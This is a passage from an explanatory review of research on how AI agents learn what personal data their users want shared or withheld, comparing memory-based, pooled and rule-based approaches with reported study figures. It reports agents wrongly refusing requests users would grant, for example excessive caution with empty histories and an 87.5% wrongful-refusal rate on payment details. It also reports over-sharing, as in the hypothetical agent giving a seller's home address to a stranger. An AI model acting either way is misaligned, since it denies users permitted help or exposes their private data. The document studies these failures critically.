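Qwen3.5-9B seems to have learned little more than to share the anonymous versions and withhold the named ones. GPT-5.4 at first withheld almost everything detailed, and the history led it to share more, which was right more often than not. But its over-sharing rose on the three most detailed versions. On the middle version, with moderate detail and partial clues to identity, over-sharing rose from 16% to 31% while under-sharing fell from 70% to 30%. People accept that version about half the time, so the trade is worthwhile only if one over-share does less than about three times the harm of one under-share. Over-sharing a home address may well do more harm than that. Claude Sonnet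 4.6 was the only model whose two error rates both fell on all nine versions.

### A memory that starts empty

CIDER's participants gave all their answers in one session of about 12 minutes, while an agent's history builds up as the person uses it. Wang and Zhang come closer to that. Their ten participants each recorded about 37 one-minute clips while shopping, cooking, commuting and so on. Software picked out distinct frames and divided each one into regions, such as a phone screen or the label on a pill bottle. The wearers marked the regions they wanted hidden and explained why. The system, EgoVeil, then had to predict those decisions, clip by clip, in the order of recording. It works as follows:

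1. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, describes each region without judging it: what it is, what state it is in, what information it shows, and what surrounds it. A parcel might become "shipping label, partly readable, name and home address, near a front door".
2. The system searches the wearer's *preference memory*, a stored record of their confirmed decisions. Each entry holds a description, the decision to hide or keep, and sometimes a reason. A separate model turns descriptions into lists of numbers, or vectors, and the system retrieves up to three entries whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the new one (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).
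3. A *reward model* reads the description and the retrieved entries and gives one score to hiding the region and another to keeping it visible. Wang and Zhang made it from Qwen3-8B by training it on other people's decisions to score the chosen action above the rejected one. The training treats the chance that a person hides something as 1 / (1 + e^−(h − k)), where h and k are the scores for hiding and keeping. If hiding scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. If it scores 0.1 higher, the chance is 52%, barely better than a coin toss.
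4. If the gap between the scores is large enough, the system takes the higher-scoring action. Otherwise it asks the wearer.
5. The wearer's answer goes into the memory. A language model first compares it with the three most similar entries. A repeated decision replaces the old entry, and a decision about a different context goes in beside it. If the new decision contradicts an old one about the same situation, the new one becomes active and the system keeps the old one but stops retrieving it.

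To test the reward model on people it had never seen, Wang and Zhang trained it on nine participants and tested it on the tenth, starting with none of that person's answers in memory. They repeated this for each participant. The system predicted the answers for each clip before they were added to memory. Hiding is the positive class, so imperfect recall means over-sharing and imperfect precision means under-sharing.

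| Reward model | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no memory | 74.59% | 15.65% | 60.17% |
| Trained on other people, no memory | 76.17% | 16.01% | 61.56% |
| Untrained, with the wearer's memory | 85.23% | 24.34% | 73.99% |
| Trained, with the wearer's memory | 91.93% | 58.01% | 84.42% |

On its own, training on other people's decisions barely helped, while a memory of the wearer's own decisions helped a great deal. Combining the two worked best, which suggests that the training mainly taught the model how to use such a memory. The full system still failed to hide about 16% of what wearers wanted hidden, and 42% of what it hid was harmless. Hiding content also made two other models less accurate when they answered questions about the videos, with accuracy falling from 49.33% to 42.67% for one and from 55.33% to 52.00% for the other.

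Wang and Zhang then measured how much a longer history helped. They split each person's clips into five consecutive groups, always tested on the last, and filled the memory from zero to four of the earlier groups. Balanced accuracy rose from 56.57% with no memory to 95.75% with the full memory, and recall rose from 25.10% to 92.22%. Precision rose too, but only from 3.73% to 39.86%. With the full memory, the system wrongly hid less than 1% of harmless regions, but these regions were so numerous that they still made up most of what it hid.

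The rise of 39 points probably overstates how much a memory usually helps. Across all clips, the same trained model scored 76.17% without a memory, so the last group must have been unusually hard for it. Oddly, the largest gain came with the fourth group, whereas in CIDER the gains shrank after the fourth situation. Since the groups were added in date order, the fourth was also the most recent, and the last clips may have shown the same rooms and screens as the ones just before them. Recognizing the same laptop again is useful in daily life, but it is easier than predicting a decision about something new. A test with only the fourth group in memory would separate the effect of more history from the effect of more recent history.

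EgoVeil also leaves out much of what makes disclosure difficult, because its descriptions cover what a region shows and where, but not who will see it or why. In terms of contextual integrity, the data type varies while the recipient and the transmission principle stay much the same. A memory like this could learn that Robb hides his address, but not that he gives it to buyers once he has accepted their offer.

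The study also doesn't show whether the rule for conflicting entries works. Wang and Zhang didn't test it separately, and participants reviewed their clips only after they had finished recording, so their preferences had little time to change. Following the newest decision would suit Robb, who allowed Muse to give out his address and later told it to stop. But it also lets a hasty tap override a considered answer, and a language model has to distinguish a change of mind from a change of context. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *HabitusMem* that an agent can't tell from stored history alone which preferences have lapsed or which situations they cover, so it often follows the wrong ones. Their system instead stores beliefs about the user, each with its evidence, scope and status. It did better than other memory systems on two general tests of personalization.

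Agents can also remember a preference correctly and still fail to act on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes an agent that stored a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email and later recommended pad thai with crushed peanuts. The best agents in that study acted properly on at most two-thirds of the preferences they remembered.

### How many questions 5% means

The results so far assume that the wearer has confirmed every earlier decision, which nobody would do. Wang and Zhang therefore also tested a system that asks only about the 5% of decisions with the smallest gap between the two scores. Without asking, the system would have got 39.64% of those decisions wrong, compared with 15.94% of randomly chosen decisions. A small gap is therefore a useful sign that the model is more likely to be wrong.

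In a second test, the system asked about 5% of the decisions in the first four groups of clips, stored the answers, and then predicted the decisions in the last group. It predicted that group more accurately when it chose the questions by score gap than when it chose the same number at random.

But 5% of one person's decisions is nearly 1,700 questions. Each participant recorded 36.6 clips on average, with 56.24 selected frames per clip and 16.38 regions per frame, which makes about 33,700 decisions. The real number is somewhat lower because Wang and Zhang excluded frames that a participant had skipped as repetitive, but they don't report how many there were. Still, 1,700 questions about 37 minutes of video would be 46 a minute, which is more than anyone would accept from glasses they wear.

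A finished product could ask far fewer questions, because many would concern the same object in successive frames and one answer could cover them all. EgoVeil already tracks regions in continuous video and reuses a decision for up to two seconds. But the study doesn't show how well the system learns from the handful of questions a day that a wearer might tolerate. An agent that sends ten messages a day and asks about 5% of them would ask one question every two days. Most people would hardly notice that, but the agent would take more than nine years to ask 1,700 questions. A percentage therefore tells us little about the burden on the person or the evidence the agent collects unless we also know the number of decisions.

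The answers were also better than an agent would likely get in everyday use. Wang and Zhang simulated them from annotations that participants had made at a desk, with a researcher present to clarify anything ambiguous. Someone interrupted in a supermarket would probably give each one less thought.

The 16% error rate on randomly chosen decisions can't be the full system's, because that system wrongly hid less than 1% of harmless regions. The first asking test probably ran with little or no memory, since Wang and Zhang didn't add the answers to the memory there. If so, the test shows that the score gap finds errors early on, when there are many to find, but it is less informative about a system that already knows its user well.

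### Large models and models on the device

A record of what a person has wanted hidden is a list of their secrets. An agent that uses GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 must send the relevant parts of that record to a company's servers. A model that runs on the person's phone avoids this, but Guo and colleagues found that small models learn much less from a history. When given six situations from the history in full text, the four models of 8 or 9 billion parameters scored between 57.77% and 63.41%, compared with 72.45% for GPT-5.4. The best of the four, with a history, scored barely higher than GPT-5.4 without one. A user who chooses a small model for privacy therefore gives up most of the benefit of personal learning.

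Simple prompting doesn't close the gap. When Guo and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step, its accuracy stayed the same with full text and fell by about three points with labels. Training may help more. EgoVeil uses Qwen3-8B, one of the weak models in CIDER, and training on nine other people's decisions more than doubled the model's precision when it had a memory to use. The two tasks differ too much to compare scores, but small models may do badly on CIDER partly because they haven't been trained to apply one person's history. However, EgoVeil isn't ready to run on smart glasses. It needs several models in sequence, and Wang and Zhang ran it offline because it was too slow for live use.

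Another approach is to build the preferences into the model. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, adds a small set of new weights to a model without changing the original ones, so each user can have their own set. Training these weights on a phone takes a lot of computation. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a second network that reads the user's text and produces the weights directly on the phone. *PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) also generates the weights, but from a description of the task, and then adjusts a small part of them using a few examples from the user. Both groups tested general personalization, and deciding what to disclose may be harder to learn. Weights are also less practical than a preference memory because a person can read and delete an entry in a memory, but can't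 find the weight that makes an agent share their address.

### Changing what happens inside the model

Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, intervene while the model is running because small models often fail to follow a user's preference even when the prompt states it. Their test uses invented people, each with 26 fields of personal data, from name to sexual orientation, and a policy listing which fields the person would share. The model receives a task, such as making an appointment, and a request for one field, and must either give the value or refuse. When the policy allowed only the name, Qwen2.5-3B failed in 67% of the cases where it should have given the name, and it shared 24% of what it should have withheld.

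Their method, REPAIR, works on *attention heads*, the many small components in each layer of a language model that draw information from earlier words. It has four steps:

1. Collect 100 labeled examples of each of three cases: the task needs the field and the user allows it, the task needs it but the user doesn't allow it, and the task doesn't need it.
2. For every attention head, train a simple classifier to recognize the three cases from the head's output. Keep the 10 to 50 heads whose classifiers do best.
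3. Run the model on the examples with the right answers attached, and record the average output of each chosen head in each case.
4. For a new request, let the classifiers vote on which case it is. If they vote for either kind of refusal, overwrite the chosen heads' outputs with the average for that refusal. If they vote for disclosure, change each head's output from h to h + αd, where d is a vector of length 1 that points from the average refusal toward the average disclosure, and α sets the strength. Here h has to stay, because it helps determine which value the model gives.

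Under the name-only policy, REPAIR cut Qwen2.5-3B's wrongful refusals from 67.06% to 4.71% and its over-sharing from 23.65% to 4.87%. Other results were weaker. Qwen2.5-7B still wrongly refused 19% to 33% of requests, depending on the policy, and its over-sharing rose slightly under two of the four policies. Before REPAIR, Gemma 3 4B gave the same response with and without the policy in 74% of the cases where the policy called for a refusal instead of an answer, and REPAIR reduced that to 38%. That measure includes cases where the model would have refused anyway, which aren't mistakes, so the over-sharing rates are a better guide.

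REPAIR needs 300 labeled examples for each policy, far more than a few corrections. Kim and colleagues also calibrated a shared version on the same number of examples drawn from all four policies, and it made fewer errors overall on three of them. A company might therefore be able to calibrate a model once for everybody. But they tested the shared version only on the policies that supplied its examples, so it may not work for a new user with an unusual policy.

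A more basic limit is that REPAIR only makes a model follow a policy that somebody has already written. To learn preferences, it would have to work alongside a method that infers the policy from the person's decisions. The policies are also very coarse, since each field is either open or closed. If Robb's address were open, Muse could have sent it just as it did, and if it were closed, a buyer who had agreed to his price could never have got the address needed to collect the keyboard.

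## The case for learning from similar people

An agent that learns only from its own user has to wait for that user to make decisions, while other people have already made many. Robb may never have considered what an agent should do when a stranger wants his address before a deal is final. Many other sellers have, and some of them generally share and withhold the same things he does. If the agent could find those sellers, their answers should predict his better than the average seller's answer would.

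### Profiles of phone users

Researchers first tried this with smartphone permissions, such as access to the camera or contact list. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Users' Mobile App Privacy Preferences*, grouped people by how comfortable they were with apps using their data for particular purposes, including advertising. Each group became a *privacy profile*, a set of sharing rules typical of its members. An assistant that can work out someone's profile can then apply all of its rules to them. Lin and colleagues found that a small number of profiles captured people's varied preferences well. Brandão, Mendes and Vilela (2022) report in *Prediction of Mobile App Privacy Preferences with User Profiles via Federated Learning* that there were four.

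Two years after Lin's study, Liu, Andersen and colleagues, in *Follow My Recommendations*, tried profiles on people's own phones. An earlier draft, *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), explains how their assistant worked:

1. For two weeks, 84 Android users had an app that let them allow or deny each permission. In the second week, it also sent them a daily message about what their other apps had been accessing, and how often. This gave the researchers 3,559 settings, 19% of them refusals.
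2. The researchers averaged each person's decisions by app category, permission and purpose, on a scale from −1 (always deny) to 1 (always allow). They estimated the missing values and grouped people with similar averages, which produced seven profiles.
3. A new user answered at most five yes-or-no questions about apps already on their phone. A decision tree put the most informative questions first and assigned the person a profile.
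4. From the profile, a classifier picked out permissions to deny. The user could accept or reject each recommendation.

*It's Automatic*, a Carnegie Mellon news release (Spice, 2016), reports that 49 of the 72 participants in the final field study used the assistant. Those 49 adopted 78.7% of its recommendations and later changed only 5.1% of the adopted settings, even though daily messages encouraged them to review their settings. That is a good result from five questions, since a typical user would otherwise face well over a hundred decisions.

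But an acceptance rate covers only the recommendations that the assistant made, and the assistant never recommended allowing anything. The draft reports on 51 of the participants, 29 of whom used the assistant. Thirteen of those 29 got no recommendations, mostly because they were permissive or had none of the relevant apps. The others accepted 123 of 167 recommendations. On the same day, people in this group denied 85 more permissions that the assistant hadn't mentioned, so its recommendations covered only 59% of what they chose to deny. Some acceptances may also reflect trust more than preference. Of the seven people who accepted every recommendation, five gave trust in the assistant as a reason.

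Most of the profiles also described very few people. One permissive profile covered 67 of the 84 original users, and the most restrictive covered two. All 84 had modified their phones to get deeper control of the software, and 78 were men, so someone less typical might have found nobody similar in the data.

Smullen, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, surveyed 994 people and tried every even number of profiles from 2 to 40. In their preferred setup, a profile recommended an answer only if at least 80% of its members agreed on it. Otherwise the assistant asked the user. With only a few profiles, placing someone took few questions, but the members of each profile disagreed so often that the assistant had to keep asking. More profiles meant fewer questions later but more mistakes. They simulated a phone with 36 apps, whose owner would have to make 324 decisions without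 help. About 45 questions gave 85% accuracy with 14 profiles, and about 30 questions gave 78% with 24 or 28. Their accuracy formula counts every question to the user as a correct answer, which slightly overstates how accurate the profiles are.

Four, seven and 28 profiles are different compromises between accuracy and effort, so it would be a mistake to look for the true number of privacy types.

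### Finding similar people without profiles

A profile assigns each person to one group for all decisions. *Collaborative filtering* instead predicts a person's choices from those of people who chose similarly before, without using groups. Shopping sites use it to suggest products. In this invented example, six sellers have decided about some of the same requests, and Robb's agent needs to predict the missing answer.

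| | Phone number to a courier | Calendar to a restaurant | Work hours to a buyer | Home address to a buyer, before a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robb** | share | share | withhold | ? |
| **Ana** | share | share | withhold | withhold |
| **Ben** | share | withhold | withhold | withhold |
| **Chloe** | share | withhold | share | share |
| **Dev** | withhold | withhold | share | share |
| **Eli** | withhold | share | share | share |

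Three of the other five would share the address, so an agent that followed the majority would send it. A simple collaborative filter instead weights each person by how often they agreed with Robb on the first three requests. Ana gets a weight of 1, Ben 2/3, Chloe and Eli 1/3 each, and Dev 0. The fraction of the total weight in favor of sharing is

(1/3 + 0 + 1/3) / (1 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0 + 1/3) = 2/7, or about 29%

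and the agent holds the address back.

If Robb's row were empty, the agent would have no weights and could only use everyone's average, which is again a shared norm. Collaborative filtering therefore doesn't remove the cold start, though it may shorten it. An empty column is equally a problem, because the filter can't predict Robb's answer to a request that nobody has decided on. This rarely matters on a phone, which has a short, fixed list of permissions, but an agent constantly gets new kinds of request.

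### Adding a language model

Wu and colleagues deal with the empty column by combining a collaborative filter with in-context learning. Their filter, LightGCN, gives every person and every request a vector. It links people to the requests they have answered and repeatedly averages vectors across those links, so people with similar answers end up with similar vectors. To predict a new answer, it multiplies the matching entries of the person's and the request's vectors and adds the products. If the total is above a set threshold, it predicts "share".

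The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives a description of the person and a list of their past decisions, each with the task, the type of data and the tool requesting it. It then predicts the next decision and gives its confidence level. In the combined system, the prompt also contains some of the filter's predictions, written as if they were further examples. For instance, one might be that the person would refuse to give a tax tool their Social Security number. Wu and colleagues include only predictions from the score ranges where the filter is wrong less than 5% of the time in either direction, which cover 35% of requests. Including all the predictions made the system less accurate.

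In a session of about 18 minutes, the 205 participants first answered questions about their attitudes to privacy, which the researchers included to make them think more carefully. Each participant then decided whether to share data for 20 tasks from a pool of 65, ranging from entertainment to finance. A single task could ask for several pieces of data. To test the predictions, Wu and colleagues used only "always share" and "never share" answers, and only from people who had given such answers on at least five tasks. That left 7,563 decisions from 181 people. In each of five rounds, the system learned from four-fifths of the tasks and predicted the decisions for the rest, so that each task was used for testing once.

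| | Accuracy | Over-sharing | Under-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Collaborative filter only | 83.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Language model with the person's own history | 84.4% | 17.9% | 14.6% |
| Both | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The two error rates are again fractions of people's refusals and of their grants.

The filter does almost as well as the language model, but it can't replace the person's own decisions, because it needs them to find similar people. Adding the filter to the language model raises accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, which is no more than the reported variation in the results. Over-sharing falls by 2.7 points, or about 63 of the 2,319 refusals, while wrongful refusals rise by about ten. If over-sharing is the worse error, adding the filter helps more than the accuracy figures suggest, although the over-sharing rates also vary by about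 two points either way.

Other people's choices are more useful for identifying which predictions an agent can trust. Wu and colleagues raised the confidence each system needed before it could decide, and left the remaining requests to the user. The language model alone reached 89.9% accuracy while deciding 18.8% of requests. The filter alone reached 95.8% on 27.3%, slightly better than the combined system's 94.4% on 25.9%. The combined system uses the language model's stated confidence, which seems to be a poorer guide than the filter's score. A simpler design might let the filter decide the requests it can predict with high confidence and pass the rest to the language model or the user.

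### What a longer record improves

Wu and colleagues also gave the combined system only part of each person's record. The accuracy figures for half and three-quarters of the record follow from the error rates.

| Part of the record used | None | A quarter | Half | Three-quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tasks | 0 | 1–4 | 2–8 | 3–12 | 4–16 |
| Accuracy | 66.9% | 77.7% | about 82% | about 84% | 85.1% |
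| Over-sharing | 30.6% | 25.4% | 21.2% | 18.7% | 15.2% |
| Under-sharing | 34.3% | 20.9% | 16.4% | 15.3% | 14.8% |

With no record, the system is less accurate than one that always shares, and the first few tasks mostly correct its excessive caution. Under-sharing then levels off, but over-sharing, the more harmful error, keeps falling until the system has the full record. Someone who looked only at accuracy might miss this improvement and conclude that there was little left to learn after eight tasks.

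"One to four past tasks" also covers more decisions than the phrase suggests. The 181 people made about 42 always-or-never decisions each, so a quarter of the record available for learning holds about eight decisions. The paper describes shortening the history in the language model's prompt but does not mention retraining the filter on the shorter record. If the filter still had the full record, the results overstate how well the system performs with short histories.

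A larger problem is that the test left out the "ask me next time" answers, which made up more than half of the total. The 85.1% therefore applies only to requests that people were ready to settle permanently, which are probably the easier ones. For the others, the right response is to ask, and the test can't show whether the system would have done so.

### Where similar people help least

Part of the argument for pooling is that people resemble one another. Wu and colleagues compared participants who had answered the same requests and found that 69.7% of pairs had a similarity of at least 60%. Much of that similarity could be due to chance, because participants allowed at least 72% of requests for every tool in the study, either always or just once. Two people who each said yes at random three times out of four would have a similarity of about 60% on the same measure.

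A better test would compare the system with one that gives everybody the most common answer to each request. Wu and colleagues don't report that comparison, but a rough version is possible for some types of data because they give the standard deviation of people's answers. For a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction who say yes. A standard deviation of 0.498 means people split about 54 to 46, so an agent that always gave the more common answer would be right about 54% of the time.

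| Type of data | Most common answer | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | about 97% | 100% |
| Travel destination | about 93% | 95.5% |
| Travel itinerary | about 62% | 75.9% |
| Driver's license number | about 60% | 71.4% |
| Employment details | about 54% | 63.6% |
| Payment method details | about 63% | 59.1% |

Where nearly everyone agrees, an agent hardly needs to know anything about its user. Where people split, the system is usually 9 to 14 points more accurate than always predicting the most common answer, but it is still wrong about a quarter to a third of the time. With payment details, it does no better than that baseline, and it refused 87.5% of the requests that people would have granted. These comparisons are approximate, because the standard deviations may include answers that the prediction test left out, and some of the percentages probably come from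 a handful of decisions (87.5% could be seven out of eight).

Performance also varied greatly from person to person. The system predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of people, but its average accuracy for the least predictable fifth was 69.7%, about the same as a rule of always sharing achieves across the whole sample. Attitudes to privacy, trust in AI and frequency of AI use didn't differ significantly between this group and the most predictable fifth. The less predictable people had shorter histories, with an average of 9.4 past tasks against 11.7, and their willingness to share varied more from one area of life to another. One of them generally shared data about travel, health and the smart home but refused requests involving shopping, finance and social life. The system predicted this person's decisions correctly 49% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that it learned a pattern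 from many decisions of one kind and applied it to areas where it didn't hold.

The filter's recommendations were also less accurate for these people. They were right 89.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the most predictable fifth. The language model followed nearly all the correct recommendations, but it also tended to follow the wrong ones, even with the person's own decisions in the same prompt. An agent might do better if it counted how often the filter had been wrong about its user and relied on it less after each mistake, much as it could reduce the weight of a shared norm.

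Wu and colleagues expect a larger and more diverse pool to improve the recommendations. It seems likely to help people whose combination of preferences is merely uncommon in a sample of 181. It would help less if someone's choices depend on circumstances missing from the record, such as a bad experience with a particular bank. In CIDER, too, much of what predicted a person's answers came from their own decisions rather than other people's view of the same situation.

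### When similar people make the same mistake

Other people's decisions are good evidence only if those people understood what they were deciding. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding data that the task didn't need to a quarter of the permission questions. Every question also carried a warning that the agent or its tools might ask for too much, but sharing unneeded data was still very common. Only 3% of participants never did it, and 90% did it in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. When a task didn't need the name of someone's online workspace, participants shared it anyway 88.9% of the time.

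Participants had also picked out the data they thought each task needed. The next table shows how often they agreed to share data, always or just once, grouped by whether they and the research team thought the task needed it.

| | Participant thought the task needed it | Participant thought it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Research team: needed** | 88.9% | 67.1% |
| **Research team: not needed** | 78.4% | 37.6% |

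The paper's text gives 78.2%, while the figures in its table add up to 78.4%, a trivial difference. The figure mainly shows that people share what they think a task requires, because the left-hand column contains the cases in which participants themselves had judged the data necessary. This makes it doubtful support for Wu and colleagues' interpretation that many users believe an AI agent even when it is wrong. The agent's request may have influenced participants' judgment, or they may have misunderstood the task on their own, and the table can't separate the two. People did respond to signs of a mistake, since the proportion of participants who never chose "never share" fell from 32% to 21.2% when the questions included unneeded data.

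A collaborative filter's predictions depend little on why people made the mistake. If most people who resemble Robb share their workspace name with a tool because they wrongly think the tool needs it, the filter will predict that Robb would share his too. He may well do so if asked, by making the same mistake, but he might not want to share the name if he knew that the tool had no use for it. Averaging over many people removes careless errors that go in different directions, but it can't remove a misunderstanding they all share.

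The accuracy figures don't show how serious this would be. Wu and colleagues say their later analyses considered only data that the tasks needed, so the system apparently never had to predict a decision about an unnecessary request. One remedy would be to use a shared norm or knowledge of the tool to check whether the task needs the data, and to consult similar people only if it does.

### What a pool of decisions gives away

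To learn from similar people, someone has to collect their decisions. Flemings and colleagues object that earlier privacy assistants required users to upload their preferences and past decisions to a central entity. That entity would then have a record of what each user wants to keep private.

The decisions can also reveal things that nobody uploaded. Smullen and colleagues found that marital status was a very strong predictor of permission choices, with divorced, widowed and never-married people more likely to refuse. Someone's choices are therefore some evidence of their marital status, though the study doesn't show how accurately anyone could guess it. An agent's records would reveal more than a phone's because they include the task. The tools in the study by Wu and colleagues included a pregnancy app. A decision about such an app suggests that the person uses one, whether the answer was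 "always" or "never".

One reply is to pool only the decisions of paid volunteers. The profiles in the phone studies are fixed once built, so a company could build them from volunteers' answers and put them on everyone's phone. Each user would answer a few questions there, and the answers would never have to leave the device. The pool needn't be large, at least for phone permissions. The draft by Liu and colleagues reports a simulation using data that Lin and colleagues had collected from 725 people. Profiles built from 80 to 100 people predicted choices almost as well as profiles built from 400. Wang and Zhang's wearable system similarly learned from nine people and then worked for a tenth person. The drawback is that volunteers can decide only about requests that researchers thought of, and an agent's requests change with every new tool.

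Another option is to leave out the most sensitive details. Smullen and colleagues accept that without facts such as marital status, their profiles would predict less well or the assistant would have to ask more questions. They expect that many people would be willing to share these facts if they had strong guarantees about how the facts would be used, but they haven't tested this.

Brandão and colleagues learn from ordinary users without collecting their decisions. The phones and the server form the profiles using encrypted or otherwise protected calculations, so the server receives each group's average preferences but not the individual choices behind them. The system then uses *federated learning*, in which each phone trains a copy of the same neural network on its owner's decisions and sends only the changes to the server. The server combines these changes into a better network for everyone.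 On 65,261 decisions from 93 people in Portugal, the method reached an F1 of 0.9, about as good as training on a central server. People had allowed about two-thirds of those requests, so a system that allowed everything would score about 0.8 if allowing is the positive class.

This is good evidence that pooling doesn't require a central list of everyone's choices, but it again comes from phones. An Android permission has the same name on every phone, whereas two people's agents may describe the same request in different words or store what they have learned in different forms. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) proposes that users voluntarily share anonymized summaries of their preferences instead of raw data. It lists two protections that researchers would still have to adapt to such varied summaries: *secure aggregation*, which lets a server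 compute a total without seeing any one person's contribution, and *differential privacy*, which adds noise so that the result barely depends on whether any particular person took part.

It is also unclear how much detail the summaries should contain, and the question is hardest for the people whom current systems predict worst. If someone tells drivers about a disability but hides it from an employer, their agent can learn only from the few people who do the same. A summary detailed enough to find those people may also identify the person, and noise that hides any one contributor will also blur a pattern that only a few share.

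## The case for acting only on stated rules and clear precedents

On the strictest of the four views, an agent that can't predict someone's preferences well should act only on a stated rule or a clear precedent, and otherwise ask. Someone who tells drivers about a disability but hides it from an employer would need only two short rules, even though few other people do the same. Mistakes would also be easier to fix, because the user could find the rule or decision behind a disclosure and change it.

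The view assumes that people can state rules that match what they want and that an agent can tell which requests a past decision covers, but both are harder than they sound.

### How well people's own rules work

In the 2000s, Norman Sadeh's group at Carnegie Mellon University built People Finder, an application that shared users' locations with their friends and colleagues. Users wrote their own rules about who could see their location and when. In a lab study, 19 people spent an average of about seven minutes writing and revising rules, and the researchers measured how well each person's rules handled 30 requests. Accuracy correlated only slightly with the time people spent or the number of rules they wrote. *Understanding and Capturing People's Privacy Preferences in a Friend Finder Application* (Sadeh, 2008) also gives results for the 12 most active users in three field trials. Their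 own rules were right 79% of the time, while a policy that software learned from their decisions was right 91% of the time.

Learning removed more than half of the errors, but the conditions were good. Users could review a log of past requests and mark mistakes, and the most active users had given the software the most to learn from.

Sadeh proposed that software suggest small changes to the rules people had written, rather than take over. People are unlikely to understand a policy that a program has learned for them, and he counted that as a source of vulnerability. In his example, Eric asks why a colleague couldn't see his location, and the system explains that only his friends can. Eric considers letting colleagues see it too. The system reminds him that he once refused a colleague named Steve, so he decides to add only his superiors. His past decision helps him write a better rule, but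 the system doesn't change the rule until he agrees.

Ordinary language might be easier to use than a rule editor. In the phone-permission study by Groschupp and colleagues, 307 people described how comfortable they were with sharing, how they weighed privacy against convenience, what they found sensitive and whom they trusted. The median person took about eight minutes. Two models then decided the same 14,682 permission requests as the participants, with and without the relevant person's statement in the prompt.

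| | Agreement | Over-sharing | Under-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no statement | 66.49% | 16.36% | 17.15% |
| GPT-4o, with statement | 70.42% | 10.43% | 19.15% |
| Mistral Medium 3, no statement | 67.40% | 10.09% | 22.52% |
| Mistral Medium 3, with statement | 69.93% | 6.42% | 23.65% |

Both error rates in this table are fractions of all requests. The statements raised agreement by less than four points, mostly by making the models more cautious.

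Individual changes ranged from a gain of 55 points to a loss of 33. Groschupp and colleagues read the statements of the ten people who gained most and the ten who lost most. Those who gained had strong, simple rules, such as "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs", and kept to them. Of those who lost, some wrote a permissive statement and then refused most requests, or the reverse, while others wrote a balanced statement and made mixed decisions. So a written statement works best for people with simple preferences, who least need a clever agent. Writing more helped only slightly. The correlation between a statement's length and agreement was 0.18, so length accounts for about 3% of the variation between people.

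A model's default decisions also affect how it applies a user's statement. More than two-thirds of people refused 31 of the requests that had no described scenario. Without a statement in its prompt, GPT-4o granted three of these and refused the other 28. With people's statements in its prompt, it refused those three only 34.8% of the time on average, compared with 91.4% for the other 28. Groschupp and colleagues didn't study this systematically, but the gap suggests that a model may still grant a request it would grant by default, even when the user's statement should have led it to refuse.

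One possible safeguard is to let the model act only when it is sure. Groschupp and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a rule that it needed 100% confidence to grant a request but only 50% to refuse one. Under this rule, it decided 64.3% of requests by itself and never granted one that the person would have refused.

The study's other figures show how GPT-4o did this. People refused about 55% of all requests. GPT-4o wrongly granted 10%, so it correctly refused about 45%, and it wrongly refused another 19%. Its refusals total about 64% of all requests, which is everything it decided at this setting. It therefore seems to have granted nothing without asking, which makes over-sharing impossible. About 30% of its automatic refusals were wrong.

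Corrections did not improve on the first statement when Groschupp and colleagues simulated them by adding eight of each person's decisions to the prompt. Agreement fell by about a point, with over-sharing down by 5 to 7 points and under-sharing up by 7 to 8. For the 71 people who had left specific feedback on the model's choices, adding their written comments raised agreement by 1.0 point, or by 1.4 when combined with the eight decisions. These gains are small, but a sentence of explanation may help more than several decisions given without one.

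### What people think they have agreed to

Robb stated a rule of sorts when he clicked "Allow Always", but he and Muse understood it differently. An agent can check for such a misunderstanding by showing the person one example that the rule allows and one that it blocks. In *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, Tonni (2026) works out how much such a preview reveals.

In the main example, someone buys a desk to fit a temporary workspace, and an AI assistant remembers the purchase. The buyer can choose whether the assistant may mention the desk when asked. They can also let the purchase influence recommendations for no task, only the original task, or any task. Together, these choices make six possible rules. A preview might show that the assistant will use the desk to suggest a matching shelf for the workspace, but won't claim that the buyer generally likes pale wood. A rule limited to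 the workspace and a rule covering any task would both produce this preview, so a buyer reassured by it still doesn't know whether the desk will influence suggestions for a new home.

Most previews have this weakness. If the buyer wants the purchase used for the original task only, there are 39 ways to pair an allowed example with a blocked one. In 36 of them, every possible rule would block the blocked example, so it eliminates none of them. No pair identifies the rule, because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four rules. Three well-chosen examples can identify it. If the event is an explicit preference instead of a single purchase, there are 12 possible rules and four examples are enough.

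The same reasoning applies to "Allow Always". Suppose Muse had shown Robb that it would give his address to a buyer whose offer he had accepted, but not to a telemarketer. He would have approved, and a stranger would still have come to his door. The useful example is a buyer whose offer he hasn't accepted, because the two readings of the rule differ in that case.

In a pilot, Tonni gave 20 people the desk example. Each chose a rule, saw a weak preview of it, and predicted what the rule would do in two new cases. Ten were wrong or unsure about at least one case. Four people expected their rule to allow a use that it blocked, and four expected it to block a use that it allowed. None of the ten who were wrong or unsure said the outcomes matched what they wanted, compared with nine of the other ten. The participants were friends and classmates who took a median of 41 seconds. The pilot shows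 that people can misread a rule they have just chosen, but nobody saw a better preview, so it doesn't show that better examples would prevent this.

Another approach is to help users write the privacy rules. Bingcan Guo, Zhiping Zhang and Tianshi Li designed Privi (2025) to do this for particular contexts, with a language model providing a sandbox. Flemings and colleagues cite Privi when they suggest that an agent could ask new users a minimal set of questions.

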